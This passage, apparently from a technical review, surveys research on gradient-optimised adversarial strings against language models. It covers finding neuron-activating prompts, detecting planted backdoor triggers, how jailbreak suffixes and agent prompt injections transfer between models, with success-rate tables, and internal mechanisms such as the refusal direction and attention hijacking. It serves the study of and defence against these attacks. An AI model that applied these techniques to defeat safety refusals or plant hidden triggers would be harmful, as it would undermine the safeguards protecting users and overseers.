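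A system prompt forbidding famous quotes also had little effect on the measure. Without that prompt, adding two optimised tokens to "Give me a famous quote" made Llama 2 produce a particular quote. Those tokens failed when the system prompt was added, but a new search found a suffix of about the same length that worked. This is easier than producing the quote from two tokens alone, because the request already narrows the answer to famous quotes.

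### Finding what excites a neuron

A neuron in a language model is a unit in one of its layers that outputs a number, its activation, for each token. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers usually search a large collection of text for the passages that activate it most. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted GCG to write such passages. They maximise

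$$f(s) + \frac{\lambda}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

where $f(s)$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt $s$, and the second term rewards text that a language model finds likely. Without that term, the search produces gibberish.

The best value of $\lambda$ varies from neuron to neuron, so the program keeps eight prompts, each with its own value between 0.1 and 10. At every step it makes 32 variants of each prompt using GCG's token swaps, then keeps the best of the 256 variants for each value of $\lambda$. This produces a range of prompts, from fairly natural ones to strange ones that activate the neuron very strongly.

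One neuron in the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia responded to phrases that introduce examples, including "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It responded even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which people rarely write, so a search through ordinary text would probably miss them. In 500 million tokens of training data, the neuron's highest activations were several units. Optimised prompts about as predictable as ordinary text exceeded them by 1 to 1.5 units.

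The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading picture of what it normally does. One neuron responds mainly to example phrases at activations above 5, but many unrelated prompts produce lower activations. A single search can also miss the strongest inputs. Over 60 runs, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. For another neuron, the prompts included words for components, numbered lists and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron did.

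Optimisation's advantage over searching existing text also depends on allowing unnatural prompts. Thompson and colleagues chose random directions in the model's internal activations and looked for text that matched each one. Unrestricted optimisation beat a scan of 100 million tokens, but when the prompts had to be reasonably fluent, the scan did slightly better. They did not try directions that respond mostly to one kind of input, but thought this would be a very valuable extension.

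### Looking for planted triggers

Someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, which makes the model produce a chosen output whenever a secret trigger phrase appears. If an auditor suspects what the output is, GCG can search for a prompt that causes it. But many strings besides the trigger may cause the same output.

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), tested this on Pythia models. The organisers trained 1,000 triggers into each model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Participants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. This was easier than a real audit, where nobody would supply the targets.

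The organisers scored submissions on forcing and recall. The forcing score measures how closely the model's output for a submitted string matches the target. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers, by averaging each trigger's similarity to its closest submission. Both scores use BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words and runs from 0 to 1. Because recall averages in partial matches, a recall of 0.17 doesn't mean that someone found 17% of the triggers.

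*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives results from one participant's experiments.

| Method | Forcing score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, best run | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Universal triggers | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | not reported | 0.14 |

GCG's strings forced the targets almost perfectly, but they were barely more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences were. The other three methods produced strings that were less similar to the triggers than random sentences. According to Maloyan and colleagues, even the best entries in the competition had a recall of only about 0.16. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* confirms that most of the recovered strings did not match the planted ones. It suggests that the gap between the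 scores for forcing targets and matching triggers widens as models get larger, but this is untested.

Finding a string that forces a harmful output doesn't prove to an auditor that someone planted a backdoor. Other properties of the model may still reveal planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues report that starting from a known trigger for one target greatly sped up the search for a string for another, which suggests that the planted triggers have something in common inside the model.

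In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) detect planted triggers in three steps. They narrow down the vocabulary, search for candidate strings, and then test each candidate with reworded prompts and small changes to tell planted triggers from accidental ones. They found the last step critical and report promising results on two collections of models with planted backdoors. The search uses the model's output probabilities instead of gradients, so an auditor doesn't need access to the weights.

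## Do strings optimised on one model work on others?

A string optimised on one model sometimes works on others, but the success rate depends heavily on the target. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that strings optimised on small open models worked on several commercial chatbots. Later tests found almost no transfer to Llama 2 or to several closed models from 2025. The results differ partly because the studies counted successes differently, and the best of several strings can do far better than the average.

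### The claim of 2023

Earlier work had found transfer between language models. Zou and colleagues mention that triggers from the smallest GPT-2 had worked on a larger version, and that about half of a set of three-token prompts from GPT-2 had worked on a later OpenAI model. Their own test was harder because developers had trained the target models to refuse.

The researchers optimised three suffixes. Two came from separate runs on Vicuna 7B and 13B together, and the third from a run that also included two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each run used 25 requests and 500 steps, and they kept the string with the lowest loss. They then joined the three suffixes end to end to make a fourth, and tested all four on 388 other requests.

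| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 (Instant) | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

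The text of the paper gives slightly different figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The last row counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked. That is a fair measure of what an attacker willing to try all four could achieve, but it overstates how reliable a single suffix is. On GPT-4, no suffix in the table worked on more than 34.5% of requests. If the three suffixes listed for GPT-4 had failed independently, at least one would have worked on about 65% of requests. The actual rate was 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix, so the suffixes must often have failed on the same requests.

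Google's PaLM-2 had even more chances to comply. Its replies varied between runs, so the researchers looked at eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. With four suffixes, that allows up to 32 replies per request. But repetition alone is unlikely to explain the 66.0% success rate, since PaLM-2 complied with none of the requests without a suffix.

Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often replied with a question about the long string's meaning. On Claude 2, all four suffixes together worked on only about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues thought a content filter in front of the model might have contributed to this.

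### Similar models and long searches

Zou and colleagues suggest that the success rate on GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT replies, making it something like a distilled copy of GPT-3.5 (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one). Researchers had found that attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. If the same is true of language models, the low rate on Claude 2 may be weak evidence of its robustness.

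They proposed testing this by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether strings optimised on the copies worked better on the originals. One of their figures compares suffixes from different source models by their average success on a group of black-box models. The best suffixes came from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, but this average doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

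Zou and colleagues also found that a longer search can make a string transfer less well. In the run on four models, the loss fell sharply in the first half and then levelled off. Success on the black-box models rose during the first half but then began to fall, apparently because the string was becoming too specialised to the models used in the search. The researchers kept the string with the lowest loss from each run, so stopping earlier might have given them higher transfer rates. An attacker can't tell from the loss when to stop, and would have to test the string during the search on a model not used to optimise it.

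### A test on 13 open models

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tests whether strings transfer among 13 open models. Meade and colleagues began with the three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used: Vicuna 7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. For each set, they optimised three strings on 25 requests. They used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, to classify the replies as harmful or not.

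They report how much a string raised the success rate compared with the same requests alone, counting any decrease as zero. Koala, another open chat model, gave harmful replies to 32% of the AdvBench requests without any string, so a string that raised that rate to 50% would score 18 percentage points.

The strings worked on some models, including MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco 7B, but only when optimised on certain sets of source models. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling-7B-β, the average gain was zero. These three models gave no harmful replies to the plain AdvBench requests, so a zero average gain means that trying three strings on each of 25 requests produced no harmful replies in 75 attempts. The researchers had optimised the strings on the same 25 requests, which should have made success more likely.

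Optimising on models that are harder to attack didn't help. Strings optimised on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. However, many of these strings hardly worked on the model they were optimised on. Those optimised on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate there by an average of only 4 percentage points. When Meade and colleagues optimised on both models together, two of the three strings produced no harmful replies from either. They stopped each search after at most 24 hours, and some had made no useful progress by then. A string that fails on the model it was optimised on is unlikely to work on another, so these failures may reflect the difficulty of the search as much as a lack of transfer.

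### Preference training and imitation

The developers of the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models had used preference training, which adjusts a model towards replies rated better than the alternatives. Many of the other models had learned to refuse only through fine-tuning on example replies. Meade and colleagues found that models trained this way could look as safe as preference-trained ones in ordinary use but were much easier to attack with GCG.

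They built one such model by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2, which had no chat training, on replies written by the chat version. Across five safety benchmarks, the new model gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests, compared with 1.0% for Starling-7B-β. Yet GCG produced a large gain against it within the first few steps. Against the chat version of Llama 2, GCG progressed more slowly and its results varied more. Strings optimised on other models also worked more often on fine-tuned models than on preference-trained ones.

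This comparison doesn't prove that preference training itself makes the difference. Llama 2's chat version had gone through much more safety training than the imitation, which was fine-tuned in a single pass over the data. GPT-3.5 also doesn't fit the pattern. Its developers had used preference training, but Meade and colleagues still reproduced the transfer to it, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4.

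The imitation of Llama 2 also allows a version of the test Zou and colleagues had proposed, although Meade and colleagues don't present it that way. If strings transfer well from an imitation to the original, those optimised on this model should have worked on Llama 2's chat version. The imitation was one of 21 sources, which included single models and groups, and even the best source other than Llama 2 7B itself produced almost no transfer to Llama 2 7B. Training a model on a target's replies is therefore not enough to make strings transfer to the target, at least with this little training.

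### Why the two studies disagree

A programming error is an unlikely explanation, because Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original check for refusal phrases and got similar results on all four models they tested.

The two studies used different judges, however. In one of Meade and colleagues' examples, the prompt combined a request for help with shoplifting and a string optimised on another Starling model. Starling-7B-β began its reply with "Sure" but then explained how to avoid stealing. A phrase check would probably count this as a success.

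The requests differ as well. Twenty-five of the instructions in AdvBench contain the word "bomb", so Meade and colleagues chose their requests from a more varied subset of 50.

They also averaged over strings, while the most striking figures from 2023 count a request as a success if any of four strings works on it. Suppose three strings work on 90%, 10% and 5% of requests. Their average is 35%, the best one works on 90%, and at least one of them works on somewhere between 90% and 100%. All three figures are accurate, but only the average shows what to expect from a single run of the search.

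The effect is large even when strings are tested on the model they were optimised on. Zou and colleagues reported an 84% success rate for one universal suffix on Llama 2. Meade and colleagues optimised three with the same settings and phrase check. The best worked on 59.7% of new requests, but the average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. They attribute the remaining difference from the 2023 result to which requests were randomly chosen for the search. With so much variation between runs, the original suffix may also have been unusually good.

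Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of variation on a much larger scale. On each of four models, they optimised 100 strings for each of 100 requests and tried every string on the other 99 requests. Some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Accounting for the specific request and string raised this to between 61% and 79%. Two studies that use different requests and only a few strings can therefore easily reach different results.

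### The best of 50 strings

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, looked for the best strings instead of averaging over them. They ran GCG separately on each of 50 AdvBench requests, producing 50 strings per source model, and tested every string with all 50 requests on five open models. A version of Llama-Guard judged the replies, so the positive results don't depend on a phrase check.

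The table shows how much the choice of strings affects the result on Llama 2, with no transfer to another model.

| Study | Strings | Judge | Success on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | One universal string, tested on new requests | Refusal phrases | 84% |
| Meade and colleagues | Best of three universal strings, tested on new requests | Refusal phrases | 59.7% |
| Meade and colleagues | Average of the same three strings | Refusal phrases | 38.0% |
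| Huang and colleagues | 50 strings, each tested on its own request | Llama-Guard 2 | 34% |
| Huang and colleagues | Best of the 50 strings, tested on all 50 requests | Llama-Guard 2 | 88% |

A string made for one request did better across 50 requests than 50 strings each made for their own. This couldn't happen if GCG always found the best string for a request, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the search usually stops far from the best string. Results varied considerably between runs with different random seeds, and some requests consistently produced better strings than others. This variation is also a reason to divide a search among several runs, as breadth-oriented versions of GCG do.

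Choosing the best string also improved transfer. The highest success rate rose from 22% to 82% on one version of Mistral and from 50% to 94% on Vicuna. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, an earlier version of the work from 2024, gives results for the 50 strings optimised on Llama 2. The best string for each target, which may have differed between targets, succeeded on 86% of requests on Mistral, 56% on Vicuna and 50% on GPT-3.5.

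Some of this success is due to luck, because the researchers chose the best strings using the same requests on which they report the results. If each of the 50 strings worked on half of all requests, the best would still score about 66% on a sample of 50 requests. Rates of 82% or 94% are too high for luck alone, but the same strings would probably do a little worse on new requests. Finding the best string for a closed model would also take 2,500 queries if 50 strings were each tried on 50 requests.

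These findings conflict less with those of Meade and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. According to Huang and colleagues, fewer than 10% of the strings were broadly effective. If exactly 10% were, a set of three would include at least one only 27% of the time. The comparison is rough because Meade and colleagues optimised each string on 25 requests instead of one. The two studies' results are also consistent about which targets are hardest. Huang and colleagues found that transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 remained fairly low even with the best strings.

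### Which models give and receive

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) show the contrast between targets most clearly in *Beyond Suffixes*. They optimised strings for 100 AdvBench requests on each of five open models, then tested the strings on all five, with GPT-4 as the judge. The search placed each string at the end of the request, but they also tried moving it to the beginning. In the table, the first figure is the success rate with the string at the end. The second counts a success if the string worked in either position.

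| Optimised on | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% / 12% | 0% / 0% | 33% / 39% | 0% / 0% | 25% / 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% / 27% | 45% / 46% | 34% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% / 13% | 1% / 1% | 94% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 19% / 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% / 25% | 4% / 5% | 44% / 59% | 40% / 41% | 24% / 73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 10% / 12% | 1% / 1% | 34% / 44% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 97% |

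Most of the variation is between target models (the columns). Strings from every other model sometimes worked on Mistral and Vicuna, but none worked on Llama 2. Qwen was fairly easy to attack directly, with GCG succeeding on 45% of requests, but strings optimised on other models almost never worked on it. On DeepSeek, strings from Qwen and Llama 2 worked more often than those optimised on DeepSeek itself, which suggests that the search on DeepSeek missed effective strings.

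Moving the string to the beginning made the most difference on Vicuna, where it raised the success rate of strings optimised on Llama 2 by 49 percentage points, although the search had never tested them in that position. It made almost no difference on Llama 2, where no transferred string succeeded on more than 1% of requests in either position. Part of the increase on Vicuna may come from having a second attempt, but a test that tries only the original position can still greatly underestimate transfer.

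Eddoubi and colleagues also ran searches that optimised the string at the beginning of the prompt. This raised the direct success rate on Qwen from 45% to 60% but lowered it on Mistral from 94% to 71%. Neither position was consistently better for direct attacks or for transfer.

Strings optimised on Llama 2 transferred best to three of the other four models, even though Llama 2 was the hardest to transfer to. Ball and colleagues found a similar imbalance between two newer small models. Strings from Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen2.5 than strings from Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2. A search on a resistant model may have to find strings that act strongly against refusal in general, while weaker strings can succeed on an easy model. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that the strings that transfer are mainly those that push a model's internal activations away from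 its refusal direction.

### Stronger strings and closed models

Huang and colleagues built this idea into the search by adding a penalty to GCG's loss for activations along the refusal direction. The search then optimises for weakening refusal as well as for making a particular opening to the model's reply likely. They ran it on Llama 3, where ordinary GCG had succeeded on only 2% of requests.

| Target | GCG | GCG with the penalty |
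|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (source) | 2% | 58% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 8% |
| Vicuna | 12% | 82% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 44% | 90% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 8% | 90% |

So transfer from Llama 3 had been poor partly because the original search rarely found a good string. A better search improved results on every target model, though most of the strings still failed on Llama 2.

The next table gives results for closed models, using the single best string from Llama 3 on 50 new AdvBench requests. It also includes AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm instead of token gradients to search for prompts.

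| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with the penalty | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 60% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with the penalty | 90% | 52% | 86% | 76% |

The paper's abstract gives 76% for GPT-4o, which is the result for AutoDAN with the penalty. Without the penalty, AutoDAN reached 56%. The best GCG string reached 22%, up from 2%. The abstract also gives rates of 48% to 90% for four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini. These rates probably also come from AutoDAN with the penalty, since the abstract's figures for the GPT models do.

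Trying more strings per request raises the success rates again. On HarmBench, the best single string succeeded on 43% of requests to o1-mini, and trying up to 50 raised this to 71%.

### Transfer to newer models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from June 2026, tested GCG strings on more recent models acting as agents, which use tools to do tasks such as managing email or making payments. Each injection was an instruction with 15 optimised tokens before it and 15 after. An attack succeeded only if software confirmed that the agent had carried out the instruction, for example by sending an email, which is a stricter standard than getting a compliant reply.

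The researchers optimised the tokens on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They optimised some strings for one combination of user task and injected instruction, and others to work on many combinations. They tested transfer only in cases where a string had succeeded at least once on Qwen3-4B, so a failed search can't explain the results below.

| Target | String for one combination | String for many combinations |
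|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Strings kept a substantial part of their effect on larger models from the same family but mostly failed on models from other developers. The rate falls from the first row to the second partly because choosing strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B raises the measured rate on that model but not necessarily on the others. Across all the study's test cases, strings for one combination had succeeded on Qwen3-4B only 23.0% of the time.

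The optimised tokens may also explain only part of the transfer to larger Qwen models, because the injected text includes the attacker's instruction in plain English, which sometimes works by itself. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked in about 25% of workplace messaging tests and 20% of banking tests, but almost never in the other two settings. The tokens may likewise explain only part of the 7.7% on Gemini, which the researchers suggest may share some exploitable structure with Qwen.

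GCG was not especially strong here. In two of the four settings, the researchers replaced its gradient-based choice of tokens with a random one, and the search succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 25% for the standard version. They had also restricted the search to ordinary printable characters and rejected strings whose tokens changed when converted to text and back. These limits make the strings usable in real documents but leave fewer to choose from. A stronger search might transfer better, as it did from Llama 3.

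GPT-5 also resisted an attack designed for it directly. The study tested TAP, a black-box method in which one language model writes injections in ordinary language and revises them based on the target's replies. TAP succeeded in 45.2% of tests on Qwen3-4B but at most 4.7% on GPT-5. Qwen's strings therefore probably failed on GPT-5 partly because GPT-5 is generally resistant to injections, and partly because the two models differ. Even so, over four separate runs of TAP, each tested six times, at least one injection succeeded against GPT-5 for 30% of the combinations of task and instruction.

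## What happens inside a model when an optimised string works?

Researchers have explained how jailbreak strings work in three main ways. A string may make the model start with a compliant opening, which it then continues, weaken the model's internal refusal signal, or draw its attention away from the request. Experiments support all three explanations, which may describe successive steps of one process. Optimised strings can also carry meaning, since models often recover a question or a fact from text that people can't read.

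### A decision in the first few tokens

GCG usually targets only the opening of a reply, so its success depends on how much the opening affects the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) first tested this on models without safety training. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which produced harmful replies to 68.6% and 85.4% of them. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had apparently learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its replies.

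To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version at every token of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model assign to $v$ as the next token. Suppose "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only possible next tokens. If the base model gives each 50% and the chat model gives them 99% and 1%, the divergence is 0.64. If the two models give the same probabilities, the divergence is zero.

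The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models continued it much as the base models would. In an attack known as prefilling, the researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer for Llama 2's chat model to continue. The model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when they wrote the first five tokens and 57.0% of the time when they wrote the first 40.

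Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training offers little opportunity to correct this. People rarely write example replies that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful openings that could be penalised.

They therefore trained Llama 2 further on 256 artificial examples. Half the time, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. The success rate of 40-token prefilling fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, and GCG's rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. This supports the idea that GCG exploits shallow training, but the extra training also included ordinary refusals, which may explain some of the improvement. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another training method that made models more resistant to prefilling and, at positions 20 to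 100, suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

### The refusal direction

At every layer, a language model computes a vector of activations for each token position. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these vectors that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

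$$r = \text{mean activation on harmful instructions} - \text{mean activation on harmless instructions}$$

They calculated this difference at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. From these candidates, they chose the direction that best controlled refusal on other instructions without changing the model's behaviour much in other ways.

The researchers then removed the direction from the activations at every layer and position. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to a length of one, this replaces an activation $x$ with

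$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

For example, if $x$ = (2, 1) and $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $\hat r$.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing the refusal direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the models' behaviour both ways.

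However, removing the direction did not always stop models from refusing. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. Something besides this direction apparently helps the model refuse when the system prompt is present.

The researchers added one optimised string to each of 128 harmful instructions for a small Qwen model. Without it, the activations at the last token before the reply normally aligned strongly with the refusal direction, and random strings of the same length hardly changed this. The optimised string reduced the alignment to about the level seen with harmless instructions. This analysis covered only one string on one model, but Ball and colleagues later found the same pattern on four models. Their most successful strings strongly reduced alignment with the refusal direction, while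 the least successful had little effect.

The name "refusal direction" may be misleading, because the method finds the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent harm or danger instead. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by comparing prompts that Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B refused with those they did not.

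*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that later research found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This may explain why Arditi and colleagues found such a large effect even though earlier researchers found that optimised strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

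Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *Minionese* describes evidence that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacked an ability. The directions for these categories differed but shared a common core, and steering along any of them had similar effects on how often the model refused.

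### Optimising against refusal

If suppressing the refusal direction causes a jailbreak, a search should be able to target that direction without specifying how the response begins. Cakar and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B. They replaced the token-forcing loss with the squared size of the activations' component along the direction. Versions of this loss covered different layers and token positions. The table compares the results of 200-step searches with those of removing the direction from the activations.

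| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to Llama Guard | Harmful according to HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No string | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| String, one layer and one position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| String, one layer and all positions | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| String, all layers and one position | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| String, all layers and all positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed from activations | 98% | 54% | 62% |

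Cakar and colleagues take the 91% result as evidence that refusal is spread across layers and positions, but the other results don't clearly support this. Targeting all layers at one position worked less well than targeting a single layer there, and HarmBench's classifier found slightly more harmful replies with the narrowest objective than with the broadest. The researchers also note that the broadest objective may have done well simply because it gave the search more gradient information.

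The strings were much better at removing refusal phrases than at producing harmful answers. The search may have been too short to suppress the direction fully, or it may have found strings that confused the model. Keeping the token-forcing loss may help because it favours strings that make the model comply. Huang and colleagues kept it alongside their refusal penalty, which greatly improved GCG's results on Llama 3.

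### Capturing attention before the reply

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between token positions. At each layer, a position receives a weighted sum of vectors from itself and earlier positions. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different weights. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. They found that the optimised string shifted these heads' attention from the request to the string, and that the heads' contribution to the refusal direction fell.

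Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied this on a much larger scale. They optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

To find out how the suffix influences the reply, the researchers stopped different parts of the later text from attending to it in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed when the template tokens just before the reply couldn't attend to the suffix. Blocking attention from the opening words of the reply had much less effect. The suffix therefore acts mainly through the template tokens, before the model writes anything.

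They also tested the route in reverse by pairing failed attacks with successful ones on the same instruction and copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed, although the prompt still contained the unsuccessful suffix.

To measure how much a suffix contributes at the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculate a dominance score. If $Y$ is the total attention output at that token and $Y_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, the score is

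$$D_T = \frac{Y_T \cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}$$

Suppose the request contributes (0.5, 1) and the suffix contributes (1.5, −1), for a total of (2, 0). The request's score is 1/4 = 0.25 and the suffix's is 3/4 = 0.75. The scores of all the tokens add up to one.

Suffixes with higher dominance tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was strongest in the later middle layers, reaching 0.55 at layer 20 in a sample of 350 suffixes (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). Much of the variation remains unexplained. The relationship persisted when the researchers measured dominance only in attacks that the model had refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of a successful jailbreak.

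Two interventions suggest that attention plays a causal role. In one, Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's objective to reward attention from the template tokens to the suffix. The average share of instructions on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

In the other, they took the contributions that the user's text makes to the template tokens and reduced the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. On a set of prompts where GCG had succeeded about 60% of the time, its success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma, 16.3% on Qwen and 23.7% on Llama. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about two points, so the change had not simply stopped the models from working.

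### How the explanations fit together

The findings are compatible with a sequence in which the suffix dominates the template tokens, the refusal signal at those tokens weakens, a compliant opening becomes likely, and the model continues it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also suggests that the template tokens are important. Its experiments took the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through a reply. Activations at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text much better than activations at the reply's own tokens. A model may therefore still have information about whether what it is writing is harmful, but that information has little influence on the next token.

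A suffix must do more than make a compliant opening likely; it must also affect the rest of the reply in some other way. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment with a compliant opening already in place. For most suffixes, blocking attention to the template tokens still made more than 60% of the jailbreaks fail. Prefilling was also more successful with optimised suffixes than with a row of exclamation marks.

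The link between attention and the refusal direction also needs more testing. Arditi and colleagues examined it for one suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes to the template tokens, but left the relation between that contribution and known directions for future work. A suffix whose contribution dominates could weaken refusal by outweighing the request's contribution, by adding a signal that opposes refusal, or both.

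### What predicts transfer between requests

Ball and colleagues looked for properties that predict whether a string optimised for one request will work on another. They measured three quantities in the activations at the end of the user's message: how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a string, how far the string reduces that activation (the push), and how far the string moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction (the sideways shift).

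Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), and adding a string to a request changes its activation from (5, 1) to (2, 3). The string lowers the activation's component along the refusal direction from 5 to 2 and raises the perpendicular component from 1 to 3.

For each language model, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 990,000 combinations of string and request. The table shows the factor by which the odds of success changed when one quantity rose by one standard deviation and the other two were at their average. These factors are converted from the published coefficients.

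| Quantity that rises | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's initial refusal activation | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Push away from refusal | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
| Sideways shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Multiplying the odds by 21 raises a 1% chance of success to about 18%, not 21%.

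Push, the amount by which the string lowers a request's activation, was associated with success on every model. After accounting for push, the request's initial activation also mattered on three of the four. This makes sense because, with equal pushes, a request that starts closer to refusal also ends closer to it.

The sideways shift is harder to interpret. Larger shifts went with more success on all four models when the researchers analysed the shift alone, but with less success on Vicuna and Llama 2 in the joint analysis. Strings that push hard away from refusal probably also tend to move the activations sideways, so much of the apparent benefit of the sideways shift may come from the push.

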